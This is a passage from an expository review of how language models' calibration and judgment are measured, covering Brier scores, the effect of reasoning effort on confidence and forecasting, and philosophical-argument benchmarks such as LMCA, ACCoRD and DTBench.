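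With language models, all four quantities can differ. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, so their confidence is almost no evidence of their accuracy. Agreement can also mislead. If a model misreads Aunt Dahlia's argument in the same way in nine runs out of ten, its agreement is 90% and its accuracy is at most 10%. Agreement is better evidence on problems where mistakes tend to vary, as they often do in arithmetic, than on problems where one mistake is especially likely.

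The timing of the confidence report also matters. *CALIBER* (2026), a method for training models to report confidence, distinguishes a model's confidence before reasoning that it can solve the question from its confidence after reasoning that its particular answer is right. A study that compared the first at low effort with the second at high effort would be comparing different quantities.

### The Brier score

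The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, introduced by Glenn Brier in 1950. It is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, where p is the stated probability that an answer is right, and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly at both low and high effort. It gives each answer a 0.7 probability of being correct at low effort and 0.9 at high effort.

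- Low effort: 0.6 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.054 + 0.196 = 0.25
- High effort: 0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33

The extra reasoning has made the model's probabilities worse. Answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25 regardless of the outcomes. The model's probabilities are no more useful than that constant answer at low effort, and are less useful than it at high effort.

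When a model gives the same probability p to every answer and has accuracy a, the score can be rewritten as (p − a)² + a(1 − a). The second term is 0.24 at both settings. The first term measures miscalibration and rises from 0.01 to 0.09, which accounts for the whole change. It is smallest when p equals a, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. This makes the score a proper scoring rule, which *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) defines as one that gives the perfect probabilistic forecast the best expected score. The average distance between p and y, without squaring, is not proper. It would fall from 0.46 to 0.42 in this example, so a researcher who used it would wrongly conclude that the model had improved when it had only become more overconfident.

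A Brier score can also stay the same when accuracy improves. If high effort had raised accuracy from 60% to 70% while confidence went to 0.9, the score would have been 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25, as before. Accuracy and the Brier score should therefore be reported together.

Real models vary their confidence from answer to answer, and their Brier score improves (falls) when that variation helps separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 open-ended questions. It gives 50 answers a probability of 0.9 and gets 45 of them right, and it gives the other 50 a probability of 0.3 and gets 15 right. It is right 60% of the time, and its score is 0.15. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Allan Murphy's 1973 decomposition to split the score into uncertainty, reliability and resolution. Uncertainty is how unpredictable the outcomes are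 (0.24 here), reliability is the penalty for miscalibration (0), and resolution is the credit for separating likely successes from likely failures (0.09). The score is uncertainty plus reliability minus resolution, or 0.24 + 0 − 0.09 = 0.15.

Two other measures each capture only part of this. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. In the first example it rises from 0.1 to 0.3. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.6 and got 60% of them right would have an ECE of zero, although its confidence would be useless for telling which answers to trust. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It doesn't measure whether confidence matches accuracy, so a model that always gave right answers 0.99 and wrong ones 0.98 would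 get a perfect AUROC.

A Brier score should also be compared with a baseline. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which uses 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, points out that a low score alone doesn't show how much a model has learned about individual questions. If only 5% of a set of events happen, giving each a 5% chance earns a low score of 0.0475 without distinguishing between them.

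### Does more reasoning improve calibration?

The most favorable evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. Each model placed its confidence in one of ten bands. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 had a lower ECE and a better Brier score than its counterpart even though it was less accurate (57% against 64%), so better calibration was not just a by-product of knowing more answers.

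Most of these pairs are separately trained models, so they differ in more than computation. The exception is Qwen3, which can run with reasoning on or off. But its main results with reasoning on match those of a different model, QwQ, in every column, which suggests a copying error. A safer comparison uses R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which the researchers ran both normally and with its reasoning blocked from the start.

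| Questions | Reasoning | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Cut off | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.206 |
| TriviaQA | Normal | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.157 |
| NonambigQA | Cut off | 45.7% | 0.359 | 0.365 |
| NonambigQA | Normal | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.241 |

Accuracy rose by about three points on each set, while the calibration error fell by nearly three quarters on one and nearly half on the other. A model trained to reason may be unusually bad at stating its confidence when it can't reason, which would exaggerate the benefit. The benefit came from the usual amount of reasoning, and appending "Wait" to make models reason beyond that did not reliably improve calibration further.

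Lacombe and colleagues varied the budget much more finely and reached the opposite conclusion. On the climate statements, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 41.7% accurate with no reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a budget between 64 and 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. In a test of 300 statements, those percentages are 125, 135, 107 and 125 correct answers. The early gain could easily be due to chance. The later fall is larger, but 768 tokens was the worst of many budgets, and selecting the lowest score exaggerates the fall.

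Their evidence on confidence is clearer. The model's average guess about the scientists' confidence was 6% too high with no reasoning and 21.3% too high with 384 tokens of reasoning. On a second set, models had to guess how certain an international cancer agency was that various substances cause cancer. There, the overestimate rose from 15.6% to 35.6%, and accuracy dropped from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as reasoning was switched on.

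The two papers use "confidence" to mean different things, so this result doesn't directly contradict Yoon and colleagues, though it appears to. Yoon and colleagues asked models how likely their own answers were to be right. Lacombe and colleagues asked models how confident scientists were in a statement, but never asked how sure the models were of their guesses. A model could label every climate statement "very high confidence" and still give itself only a 40% chance of having matched the experts. The climate experiment shows that more reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimate scientific certainty, which is a worrying failure of judgment but not a failure of calibration in the sense used here.

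Later findings also differ, partly by task. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) tested models on questions with several valid answers, where a model can be overconfident if it stops after finding a few. Longer reasoning made models more cautious, and their confidence fell as the questions became harder. With short reasoning, models missed more of the valid answers on harder questions but stayed just as confident.

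Reasoning seems to help less with obscure facts. In a trace that Zhao and colleagues examined, gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong, and it sometimes invented details that supported its first guess. They connect this to a broader pattern in which models that reason for longer attempt more questions they would otherwise have declined, and so give more false answers. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that hallucinated answers had the highest confidence of any kind of error, both before reasoning (0.837 on average) and after it (0.758). The drop was too small to expose the hallucinations. Failures of reasoning had the lowest confidence. This suggests that a model's stated doubts are more useful for detecting faulty reasoning than made-up facts.

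Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that larger reasoning budgets can induce overconfidence, but their paper deserves the least weight of those discussed here. They tested the budgets on one model with 8 billion parameters, using 47 trick questions, and only 42% of all the responses they collected were usable. As the budget grew, the model's overconfidence (its average confidence minus its accuracy) fell from 49 percentage points to 24.5, the reverse of what the title suggests. They also report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.015 at the largest budget. That can't be right if the overall gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.245, because ECE is the weighted average size of the gaps within separate confidence bands, which can't be smaller than the overall gap.

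Together, the better studies suggest that a model's confidence in its answers is often more accurate when it does some reasoning than when it does none, particularly when there are alternatives to consider. Nobody has shown that further reasoning reliably helps.

### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting is closer to judgment than trivia is because the forecaster has to weigh incomplete evidence, and forecasts are checked against an independent outcome. But very few forecasting studies vary how much computation the model uses, and some comparisons that look relevant have scoring problems.

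Nel reports that GPT-5.2, run at its "xhigh" setting, had the worst calibration of his five models, with an ECE of 0.395 against 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5, and concludes that enhanced reasoning harms calibration. But he ran each model at only one setting, so any difference between the two companies' models could explain the gap. The 0.395 figure is also doubtful, because the prompt asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", and GPT-5.2 evidently reported its confidence in whichever answer it chose. It gave a number below 50% only once in 300 questions. If those numbers were probabilities of "yes", it would have predicted "yes" almost every time and been right about 40% of the time, which is how often the events happened, but its accuracy was 65.3%.

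That misunderstanding greatly changes the score. If a model answers "no" with 95% confidence and is correct, its squared error should be 0.0025, but it becomes 0.9025 if the answer is read as a 95% chance of "yes". Nel's other figures are more believable. GPT-5.2's average confidence was 80.1%, about 15 points above its accuracy, while Claude's was between 4 and 5 points above. GPT-5.2 was probably more overconfident than Claude, but by much less than the headline figures imply.

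Karkar and Chopra's test may have the same problem. GPT-4.1 got 88% of 25 geopolitical questions right but had a poor Brier score of 0.40, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 84% right and scored 0.12. GPT-4.1's score may reflect an ambiguous prompt rather than poor calibration. The prompt asked for a confidence without saying in what, and the scoring formula treats it as the probability of "yes". The printed examples include one "no" with a confidence of 0.34 and another with 0.85, so the models appear to have understood the request in both ways.

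Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, ran GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high effort on 90 Polymarket questions that resolved in May 2026. An agent that could search the web and reason freely made much worse forecasts at low effort. Their own system was much less sensitive to effort. That system has the model start from a statistical estimate, such as one based on a share's past volatility, and then multiply the odds by a stated factor for each further consideration.

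This is the most direct evidence that effort improves forecasts of real events. But the free-form agent also seems to have searched more at higher effort, so the improvement may have come from the extra searching rather than more reasoning, as in Zhao and colleagues' test with a search tool. Giving the model the same documents at every effort setting would separate the two. The sample is also small, and forecasts about the same market on the same days tend to be right or wrong together.

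Other forecasting studies have found little benefit from reasoning, though their tests could easily have missed one. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tried a range of prompts, including two that asked for a chain of thought. These two improved the average Brier score by 0.007 and 0.008 over some 450 forecasts, which is within chance. But the results varied enough that the true improvement could be about 0.02, which would be useful, given that Cao and colleagues' whole system improved GPT-5.4's score on Polymarket by only 0.012. *When Reasoning Fails* (2025) found that as the task of predicting stock returns grew more complex under a fixed reasoning budget, reasoning models did no better than direct models or simple classical methods. But daily returns are so close to random that even a much better forecaster would be hard to tell apart from the others.

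Overconfidence also persists in models that reason. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were typically overconfident, especially about events to which they assigned high probabilities. OpenAI's o3 was better calibrated than most when asked for a forecast directly, but not when asked to write the forecast as a narrative, so calibration depended on the format of the request as well as the model.

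### Clinical judgment

The script concordance test is designed to assess clinicians' judgment under uncertainty. A clinician reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, receives a new piece of information, and rates from −2 to +2 how much less or more likely the information makes the diagnosis. There is no single correct answer, so the credit for each rating depends on how many members of an expert panel chose it. If six of ten experts chose +1, three chose +2 and one chose 0, then +1 earns full credit, +2 earns half and 0 earns a sixth.

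McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning*, gave 750 such questions to ten models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at about 68%, but GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, came second at about 64%, ahead of other reasoning models. The models did worse than experienced doctors and chose the extreme ratings too often, which the researchers interpret as overconfidence.

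The result is consistent with the worry that reasoning makes models overconfident, but doesn't establish it, because the study compares different models rather than one model at different levels of effort. A rating of +2 means that the new finding matters a great deal, and a model could give that rating while unsure of its reading of the case. The scoring also rewards agreement with the expert panel, so a model that correctly judged a finding more important than most of the experts did would lose credit. Running one model at several effort settings on these questions, and asking separately for its confidence in each rating, would be a better test.

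### When the choice of score reverses the result

Even with an independent target and a proper rule, the conclusion can depend on the score. When Yoon and colleagues removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" from a model's reasoning before it stated its confidence, its ECE on TriviaQA worsened from 0.042 to 0.109, but its AUROC improved from 0.782 to 0.837. The model became overconfident but better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared forecasters trained with five different proper scores as the reward. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score and AUROC, while training on the logarithmic score gave the best logarithmic score and the lowest calibration error.

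Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found a complete reversal in *Is Capability a Liability?*. They took snapshots of simulated worlds from Freeciv, an empire-building computer game, and asked up to 28 models to forecast quantities such as a nation's future treasury. For some questions, the models forecast only whether a quantity would pass a threshold, and the researchers scored these forecasts with the Brier score. For others, the models forecast a full range of possible values, and the researchers used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold.

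At the longest horizon, more capable models did better on the Brier score (a rank correlation of +0.45 with a general capability index) and worse on CRPS (−0.42, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02). The correlation also changed sign when the researchers calculated Brier scores from the full-range forecasts, so the difference did not come from how the questions were asked.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A disease has caused 1,000 cases this month and will cause 1,200 next month. A cautious model gives a 30% chance of 800 cases and a 70% chance of 1,200. A bolder one gives 10% to 800, 60% to 1,200 and 30% to 10,000. The bolder model predicts better whether cases will exceed 1,000, with a Brier score of 0.01 against 0.09. But it does far worse at predicting the number of cases as measured by CRPS, which adds up the squared errors along the whole scale. The cautious model's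 only error lies between 800 and 1,200 and comes to 0.3² × 400 = 36. The bolder model's error is 0.1² × 400 = 4 over the same stretch, plus 0.3² × 8,800 = 792 between 1,200 and 10,000, or 796 in all.

The stronger models in the study made a similar mistake. They recognized rapid growth and raised their highest estimates to follow it, but the growth then stopped. In simulated series that grew in a straight line before falling, stronger models did better on CRPS as well. On 1,339 real pre-vaccine measles seasons, CRPS again got worse with capability at long horizons, while the Brier score stayed flat. The right score depends on the decision. A hospital deciding how many beds to buy needs the full range, but someone betting on whether cases will rise needs only the threshold.

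Merrill and colleagues varied the capability of the models, not the amount of reasoning. In the tests on real data, they held reasoning models to minimal effort. The inversion in the game was stronger (−0.56) among models with reasoning on, but these were a different set of models, so the result doesn't show what would happen if one model reasoned for longer. An experiment that varied effort could still produce the same inversion, so the choice of score should be checked before accepting a claim that extra computation improves judgment.

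### When confidence is useful evidence

Confidence can still be useful when it matches accuracy. We rely on a weather forecaster's 80% because past forecasts of 80% came true about that often, and we could reasonably treat a model the same way. When R1-Distill-Qwen-32B stated confidence above 60% on TriviaQA, its accuracy closely matched that confidence. Someone using it for similar questions could act on its confident answers and check the doubtful ones. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a model that was often confident when wrong but, after training, became uncertain when wrong, with no loss of accuracy.

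So calibrated confidence is evidence, but only under the conditions in which someone has checked the calibration. *Beyond Calibration* found that translating questions into another language usually changed calibration very little, but switching to different questions can change it much more. The same R1-Distill model, reasoning in the same way, had an ECE of 0.042 on TriviaQA and 0.195 on NonambigQA, though both are collections of short factual questions. Its confidence rarely fell below 55% on either. This did little harm to its calibration on TriviaQA, where it answered most questions correctly, but made it badly overconfident on NonambigQA, where it answered fewer than half correctly.

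Calibration also has to be checked again when the effort level changes. In the worked example, the model's 0.7 at low effort is ten points too high, and its 0.9 at high effort is thirty points too high. A user who had learned to subtract ten points at low effort would still be twenty points too high after doing the same at high effort. But checking calibration at high effort requires a target to score answers against, and an experimenter who has one can measure accuracy directly. Rising confidence therefore adds little to a test of whether extra computation helped. Confidence is useful for new questions of the same kind whose answers aren't known yet, such as next month's forecasts. Most ethical questions never resolve, so there is no track record for checking a model's 90% confidence on them.

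## Judging arguments when there is no answer key

When a question never resolves, experimenters can't score a model's verdict on it as they would a forecast. Cooper and colleagues proposed instead scoring how closely the model's rating of a single critique matches an expert's. Their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), has produced some of the most direct evidence on whether extra computation improves philosophical judgment. The answer so far depends on what the experimenters compared.

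### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Philosophers still disagree about utilitarianism, roughly the view that we ought to do whatever produces the most well-being overall, but they agree much more about the arguments for and against it. Cooper and colleagues imagine that Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob objects that it struggles with infinite amounts of well-being. Bob's objection is sensible if Alice hasn't mentioned infinities and nearly irrelevant if she limited her claim to finite cases. We can see this without deciding whether utilitarianism is true. Cooper and colleagues also point out that few big philosophical debates have been settled, but both sides often agree on which arguments matter, and textbooks mostly teach those arguments.

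The experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales, including centrality and strength. Centrality is how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false. Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product is roughly the share of the position that the critique refutes. In an example from the rubric, the position is that Z is 75% likely, because X and Y are independent, each is 50% likely, and either would make Z true. Refuting X lowers the probability of Z from 75% to 50%, a third of the way to zero, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique only halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5 and it refutes about a sixth of the position.

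Four other scales cover correctness, clarity, irrelevant content and whether the critique keeps to a single issue. To get the overall rating, the expert starts with centrality times strength and adjusts for everything else.

Two critiques of the argument about Aunt Dahlia show how the scales work. One is that the first premise, about what she believes, already contains an "ought". The other is that the second premise, that all her beliefs are true, is implicitly a moral claim. Three experts rated them as follows.

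| Scale | First premise contains an "ought" | Second premise is a moral claim |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.10 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | 1, 1, 1 | 0.90, 1, 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

Both critiques are clear and attack something the argument depends on, so a judge has to work out which one is right. Claude Opus 4 failed to, and gave the first a strength of 0.9.

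### The weighted pairwise ranking error

Averaging the squared differences between a model's ratings and an expert's, as the Brier score does for probabilities, rewards the model for avoiding extremes. If the expert's ratings were all 0 or 1 and a model picked the right side 80% of the time, its average squared error would be 0.20 by answering 0 or 1, but 0.16 by answering 0.17 or 0.83. Cooper and colleagues found that only a few leading models had a lower squared error than they would have had by giving every critique the dataset's average rating, slightly above 0.3.

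Their main measure therefore uses only the order of a model's ratings. For each pair of critiques of the same position, the model's loss is zero if it ranks them in the same order as the expert, the difference between the expert's two ratings if it reverses the order, and half that difference if it rates them equally. The weighted pairwise ranking error averages this loss over the pairs for each position and then over positions, so a lower error is better.

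Suppose an expert rates three critiques of one position 1.0, 0.4 and 0, and a model rates them 0.95, 0.5 and 0.9.

- First and second: same order, loss 0
- First and third: same order, loss 0
- Second and third: reversed, loss 0.4

The error is 0.4/3, or 0.13. The model overrated a worthless critique by 0.9, but received no penalty when that critique was paired with the excellent one because it rated the excellent one slightly higher. If it had rated both 0.9, the penalty would have been 0.5 and the error would have been 0.30. The measure therefore detects when a model overrates the wrong critiques, but not when it overrates all of them.

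Random ratings had an error of 0.173 on the dataset. Random guessing produces half the maximum error on average, so a model that reversed every pair would have an error of about 0.35. Claude Opus 4.1 had an error of 0.090, so it got about 26% of the comparisons wrong, weighting each by the size of the expert's preference.

### Adding a thinking mode

Six of the ten pairs that Cooper and colleagues tested compare the same model with its thinking mode off and on. The other four compare separately trained models. For the Claude models, thinking mode had a budget of 10,000 tokens.

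| Model | Error, thinking off | Error, thinking on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 | −0.004 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 | −0.005 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 | +0.014 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 | +0.006 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 | −0.011 |

The changes add up to zero. Each score has a 95% interval of about ±0.02, wider than any of the changes, although comparing the two settings critique by critique would be more precise than comparing their intervals. A benefit of 0.01, which would remove about a tenth of a typical model's error, could easily have gone unnoticed.

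The experiment compared visible reasoning with visible reasoning plus a separate thinking phase, so its results don't show that reasoning fails to help models judge philosophical arguments. The prompt told every model to think step by step before giving its rating, so a model with thinking mode off presumably still reasoned in its visible answer. Claude Opus 4's long, mistaken assessment of the objection about Aunt Dahlia shows how much reasoning a visible answer can contain. Cooper and colleagues also don't report how many tokens the models used, and they ran no formal control task at the same settings.

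The result surprised them a little, because they believe that longer reasoning can help with these ratings. They present their explanation, that training on mathematics and code doesn't carry over, as a guess, and they didn't test it by varying how a model was trained. The result has at least one other plausible explanation, which is that the visible reasoning had already provided most of the benefit. If so, models should do worse when they have to rate a critique without writing any reasoning first.

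### Ratings with no written reasoning

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 study based on LMCA, made that comparison as a preliminary check. The researchers mainly wanted to train a model to rate critiques in a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. They asked Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-27B for a digit from 0 to 9 and read off the probability it gave each digit. Its rating was the weighted average, so a 70% probability on 8 and 30% on 3 gave a rating of 6.5.

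Written reasoning reduced Qwen's ranking error by 8%, from 0.1082 to 0.0997. It reduced the error of Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge, by 23%, from 0.0651 to 0.0501. The researchers emphasize how little Qwen lost by skipping the reasoning, since Qwen was the model they planned to train. The Opus result is more interesting for the question of what extra computation adds.

However, the researchers also collected ratings differently in the two conditions. With reasoning, they averaged three ratings of each critique. Without reasoning, they used Qwen's digit probabilities. Anthropic doesn't provide these for Opus, so they turned off its extended thinking, asked for a number from 0 to 99 and averaged eight answers. The unequal numbers of samples probably didn't create the benefit of reasoning, because they should have favored the condition without it. Averaging eight answers removes more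 random variation than averaging three, and using Qwen's probabilities removes sampling variation altogether.

The difference in rating formats is harder to dismiss. A model may use a scale from 0 to 99 differently from a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody knows how that affected its rankings. Format can matter a lot on tasks like this. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models and concluded from follow-up experiments that many low scores came from the output format and the framing of the task, not from an inability to reason. The judge-training study also gives no margin of error for its four figures. Its evidence that reasoning helps is suggestive, and a repeat with the same scale and number of samples in both conditions would make it much stronger.

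The two studies are compatible. Some written reasoning may help a model judge arguments while an added thinking phase helps little, much as Yoon and colleagues found for calibration. But Opus 4.8 is newer than any model in the thinking comparison, and it may be better at using reasoning on philosophical questions. Running Opus 4.8 with no written reasoning, with reasoning in the visible answer, and with thinking mode on would distinguish these explanations.

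Training improved Qwen far more than written reasoning did. The researchers trained it on a few hundred expert ratings, with no examples of reasoning, and it still gave its ratings in a single pass. On one of five splits of the data, its error on critiques it hadn't seen fell from 0.1106 to 0.0758 after three epochs of training. In a follow-up, twelve epochs reduced it to 0.0532. So a model can judge badly in a single pass even when the task doesn't require longer reasoning, perhaps because it hasn't learned the experts' criteria. The training and test ratings came from the same source, though, so Qwen may have learned that source's preferences as well as better judgment.

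Most of the improvement was on weak critiques. One test set contained 100 critiques that the expert rated 0.1 or lower. Before training, Qwen gave the 58 written by models an average of 0.72 and rated 29% of them at 0.9 or above. It gave the 42 written by people an average of 0.62 and rated 10% of them that highly. After training, it rated none of the 100 at 0.9 or above.

Qwen may have given model-written text higher ratings for its fluent, confident style. The dataset may also exaggerate the problem, because its creators used models to select some of the critiques, including some that those models had wrongly rated highly. Weak model-written critiques were therefore more likely to be included if a judge would overrate them.

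The researchers tested Qwen on reworded critiques to check whether training had merely taught it to recognize a style. It kept its advantage over the untrained model, so it hadn't just memorized phrases. On Mandarin translations, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on two of the five divisions of the data. In the follow-up, though, longer training reduced its error on translations almost as much as on the English originals. Some superficial cues survive rewording, including length, which often influences evaluators, and the researchers acknowledge that their test can't rule them out.

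### Why consistency is not enough

Even before training, Qwen gave reworded critiques almost the same ratings as the originals, but it also gave very high ratings to worthless critiques.

Consistency is an attractive measure because it doesn't require an answer key. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes ACCoRD, a benchmark in which separate instances of a model give probabilities or preferences that are then checked for consistency. If a model gives a 30% chance that insects are conscious and a 40% chance that insects are conscious and feel pain, at least one answer is wrong, whether or not insects are conscious. Models generated nearly 14,000 consistency constraints of 18 types, and the researchers checked and approved 567 for scoring.

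Some constraints require philosophical knowledge. Oesterheld's example uses Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome, which here is taking only the closed box. A model should therefore be at least as confident that you should take only the closed box as it is that evidential decision theory is correct.

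A perfect judge would satisfy every valid constraint, so an inconsistency proves that something has gone wrong. But many constraints are also satisfied by a model that has worked out all the implications of a false belief, or by one that gives every statement a probability of 50%. The second model never rates "A and B" as more likely than A, and its probabilities for A and not-A always add up to one.

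A model's judgment can even improve as it becomes less consistent. Suppose that a party wins an election and then raises taxes. At low effort, a model gave a 20% chance that the party would win and a 10% chance that it would win and raise taxes. These forecasts are consistent but poor, with an average Brier score of 0.725. At high effort, the model raises the second probability to 80% and leaves the first at 20%. The new forecasts contradict each other, but their average Brier score improves to 0.34. Perfect judgment requires perfect consistency, but a model that corrects only one of two related mistakes may improve while violating a constraint it used to satisfy.

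In *a preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure*, Oesterheld tested how closely consistency and judgment correlate. He approved 398 slightly reworded LMCA critiques and measured how much each model's average rating changed with the wording. He then divided that change by how much the model's ratings varied across the dataset, because a model that gives everything the same rating would otherwise look perfectly consistent. Across 32 models, the correlation between inconsistency and ranking error was 0.38 with one extremely inconsistent model excluded. With that model included, it was 0.19. GPT-4.1 Nano was among the most consistent models, yet its ranking error in the original study was 0.173, the same as for random ratings.

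A second experiment is more relevant to effort because it varied the conditions for a single model. Oesterheld ran GPT-5 Nano with 116 combinations of prompts and sampling settings. Those that made it more consistent also tended to make it a better judge, but the correlation was only 0.24. Measurement noise probably hid some of the relationship. In a similar, incomplete experiment with an older Claude model, the correlation was 0.03. If high effort made a model more consistent, that would be a reason to look for better judgment but weak evidence of it. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of training models for self-consistency, also concedes that consistent behavior and explanations don't guarantee honesty.

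### DTBench and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

A third benchmark, DTBench, consists of multiple-choice questions about problems like Newcomb's, in which an agent's decision is evidence of what someone predicted it would do or of what its copies will do. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI benchmarks, 407 of the questions have correct answers, which a second expert checked. Random guessing scores 40%. Another 130 questions ask for a model's own attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. These have no correct answer, and the benchmark doesn't score them.

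The scored questions test whether a model understands the theories and can apply them, but only the unscored ones, about which theory to accept, require judgment in the sense used here. DTBench might therefore be more useful as a control task than as a test of judgment, because its scored questions have checkable answers but are closer to philosophy than competition mathematics is. It is already too easy for the strongest models, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the scored questions correctly.

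The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines the three benchmarks, with LMCA counting for 60% and ACCoRD and DTBench for 20% each. A score of zero corresponds to random guessing. On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would score about 85 on LMCA, because the human ratings are noisy, and about 100 on the other two. The highest realistic index score is therefore about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100).

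A model's overall index score can rise without any improvement in judging arguments. If its DTBench score went from 50 to 97 and nothing else changed, the index score would rise by 9.4 points. The LMCA part of the index isn't directly comparable with the earlier thinking results either. Epoch AI explains that this part is now 100 times the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, whereas the earlier results used the ranking error.

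The index also doesn't measure what effort adds, because Cooper and colleagues run every model at its maximum effort and token limit. Suppose one model would score 68 at low effort and 70 at maximum, while another would score 40 and 70. Both would get 70 on the index, although the extra effort adds 2 points for the first and 30 for the second. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, but newer models differ in both their training and how long they can reason, and the trend doesn't separate the two. Running models at maximum effort is still a reasonable way to find out how well the best ones can do.

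### Expert agreement as a target

All the LMCA results assume that expert ratings can stand in for the truth. Most of these ratings come from one person, Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments in the current dataset. The other experts contributed 695 of the 2,140 ratings, so fewer than half of hers can be compared with another expert's. In the original study, the researchers ranked the models against her ratings alone.

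Other people who rated some of the same critiques agreed with Cooper more than the models did. Cooper and colleagues measured disagreement as a weighted average of the differences across the rating scales. On the 209 critiques that both Oesterheld and Cooper rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, while those of GPT-5, the best model in the study, differed by 0.208. Two other raters, who rated fewer critiques, also agreed with her more than GPT-5 did.

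The researchers examined 52 critiques more thoroughly. Four experts rated all of them and two more rated some, at first without seeing each other's ratings. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. The six raters' initial ratings differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13, and their final ratings by 0.06 to 0.07. Some of the early disagreements were simple misreadings, which discussion should fix. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This is good evidence for the dataset's premise that people can agree about an argument while disagreeing about its conclusion.

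Agreement after eight hours of discussion is weaker evidence than agreement beforehand, because people can persuade each other of mistakes. The researchers kept the independent first ratings, which are a better guide to how reliable a single expert is.

Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One was about a critique of the position that poverty doesn't make people less free, since only interference by others can do that. The critique was that it would be strange to call someone born without legs free to walk, but not someone whose government removed their legs at birth. One expert rated the critique 0.35 overall, and the other three rated it between 0.70 and 0.78. They disagreed about how intuitive the comparison was, and more careful reading is unlikely to settle that.

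The raters also have a lot in common, so agreement among them can't reveal a mistake they all make. The four main raters work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and many of the texts are about decision theory and AI safety. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

A shared outlook could determine whether extra reasoning counts as an improvement. One position in the dataset is that choosing an embryo that will be deaf is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique appeals to person-affecting views, which hold that an act is wrong only if it is bad for a particular person, and the deaf child would otherwise not have existed. Many people find such views intuitive, but philosophers have raised serious objections to them, and the raters didn't always agree on how much those objections should lower the critique's rating. If a model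 thinks of the objections at high effort and lowers its rating, it moves closer to an expert who took them into account and further from one who rated the critique at face value.

The ratings are not fully independent of the models either. Cooper rechecked her largest disagreements with the strongest model judges and corrected some of her ratings. This probably made the ratings more accurate, but it also favors the models. If she had made ten mistakes and the models shared four of them, checking only the disagreements could correct the other six and leave those four in place. Rechecking a random selection would have avoided this bias. In the test with 52 critiques, she thought that seeing the models' judgments had helped little compared with checking her work again.

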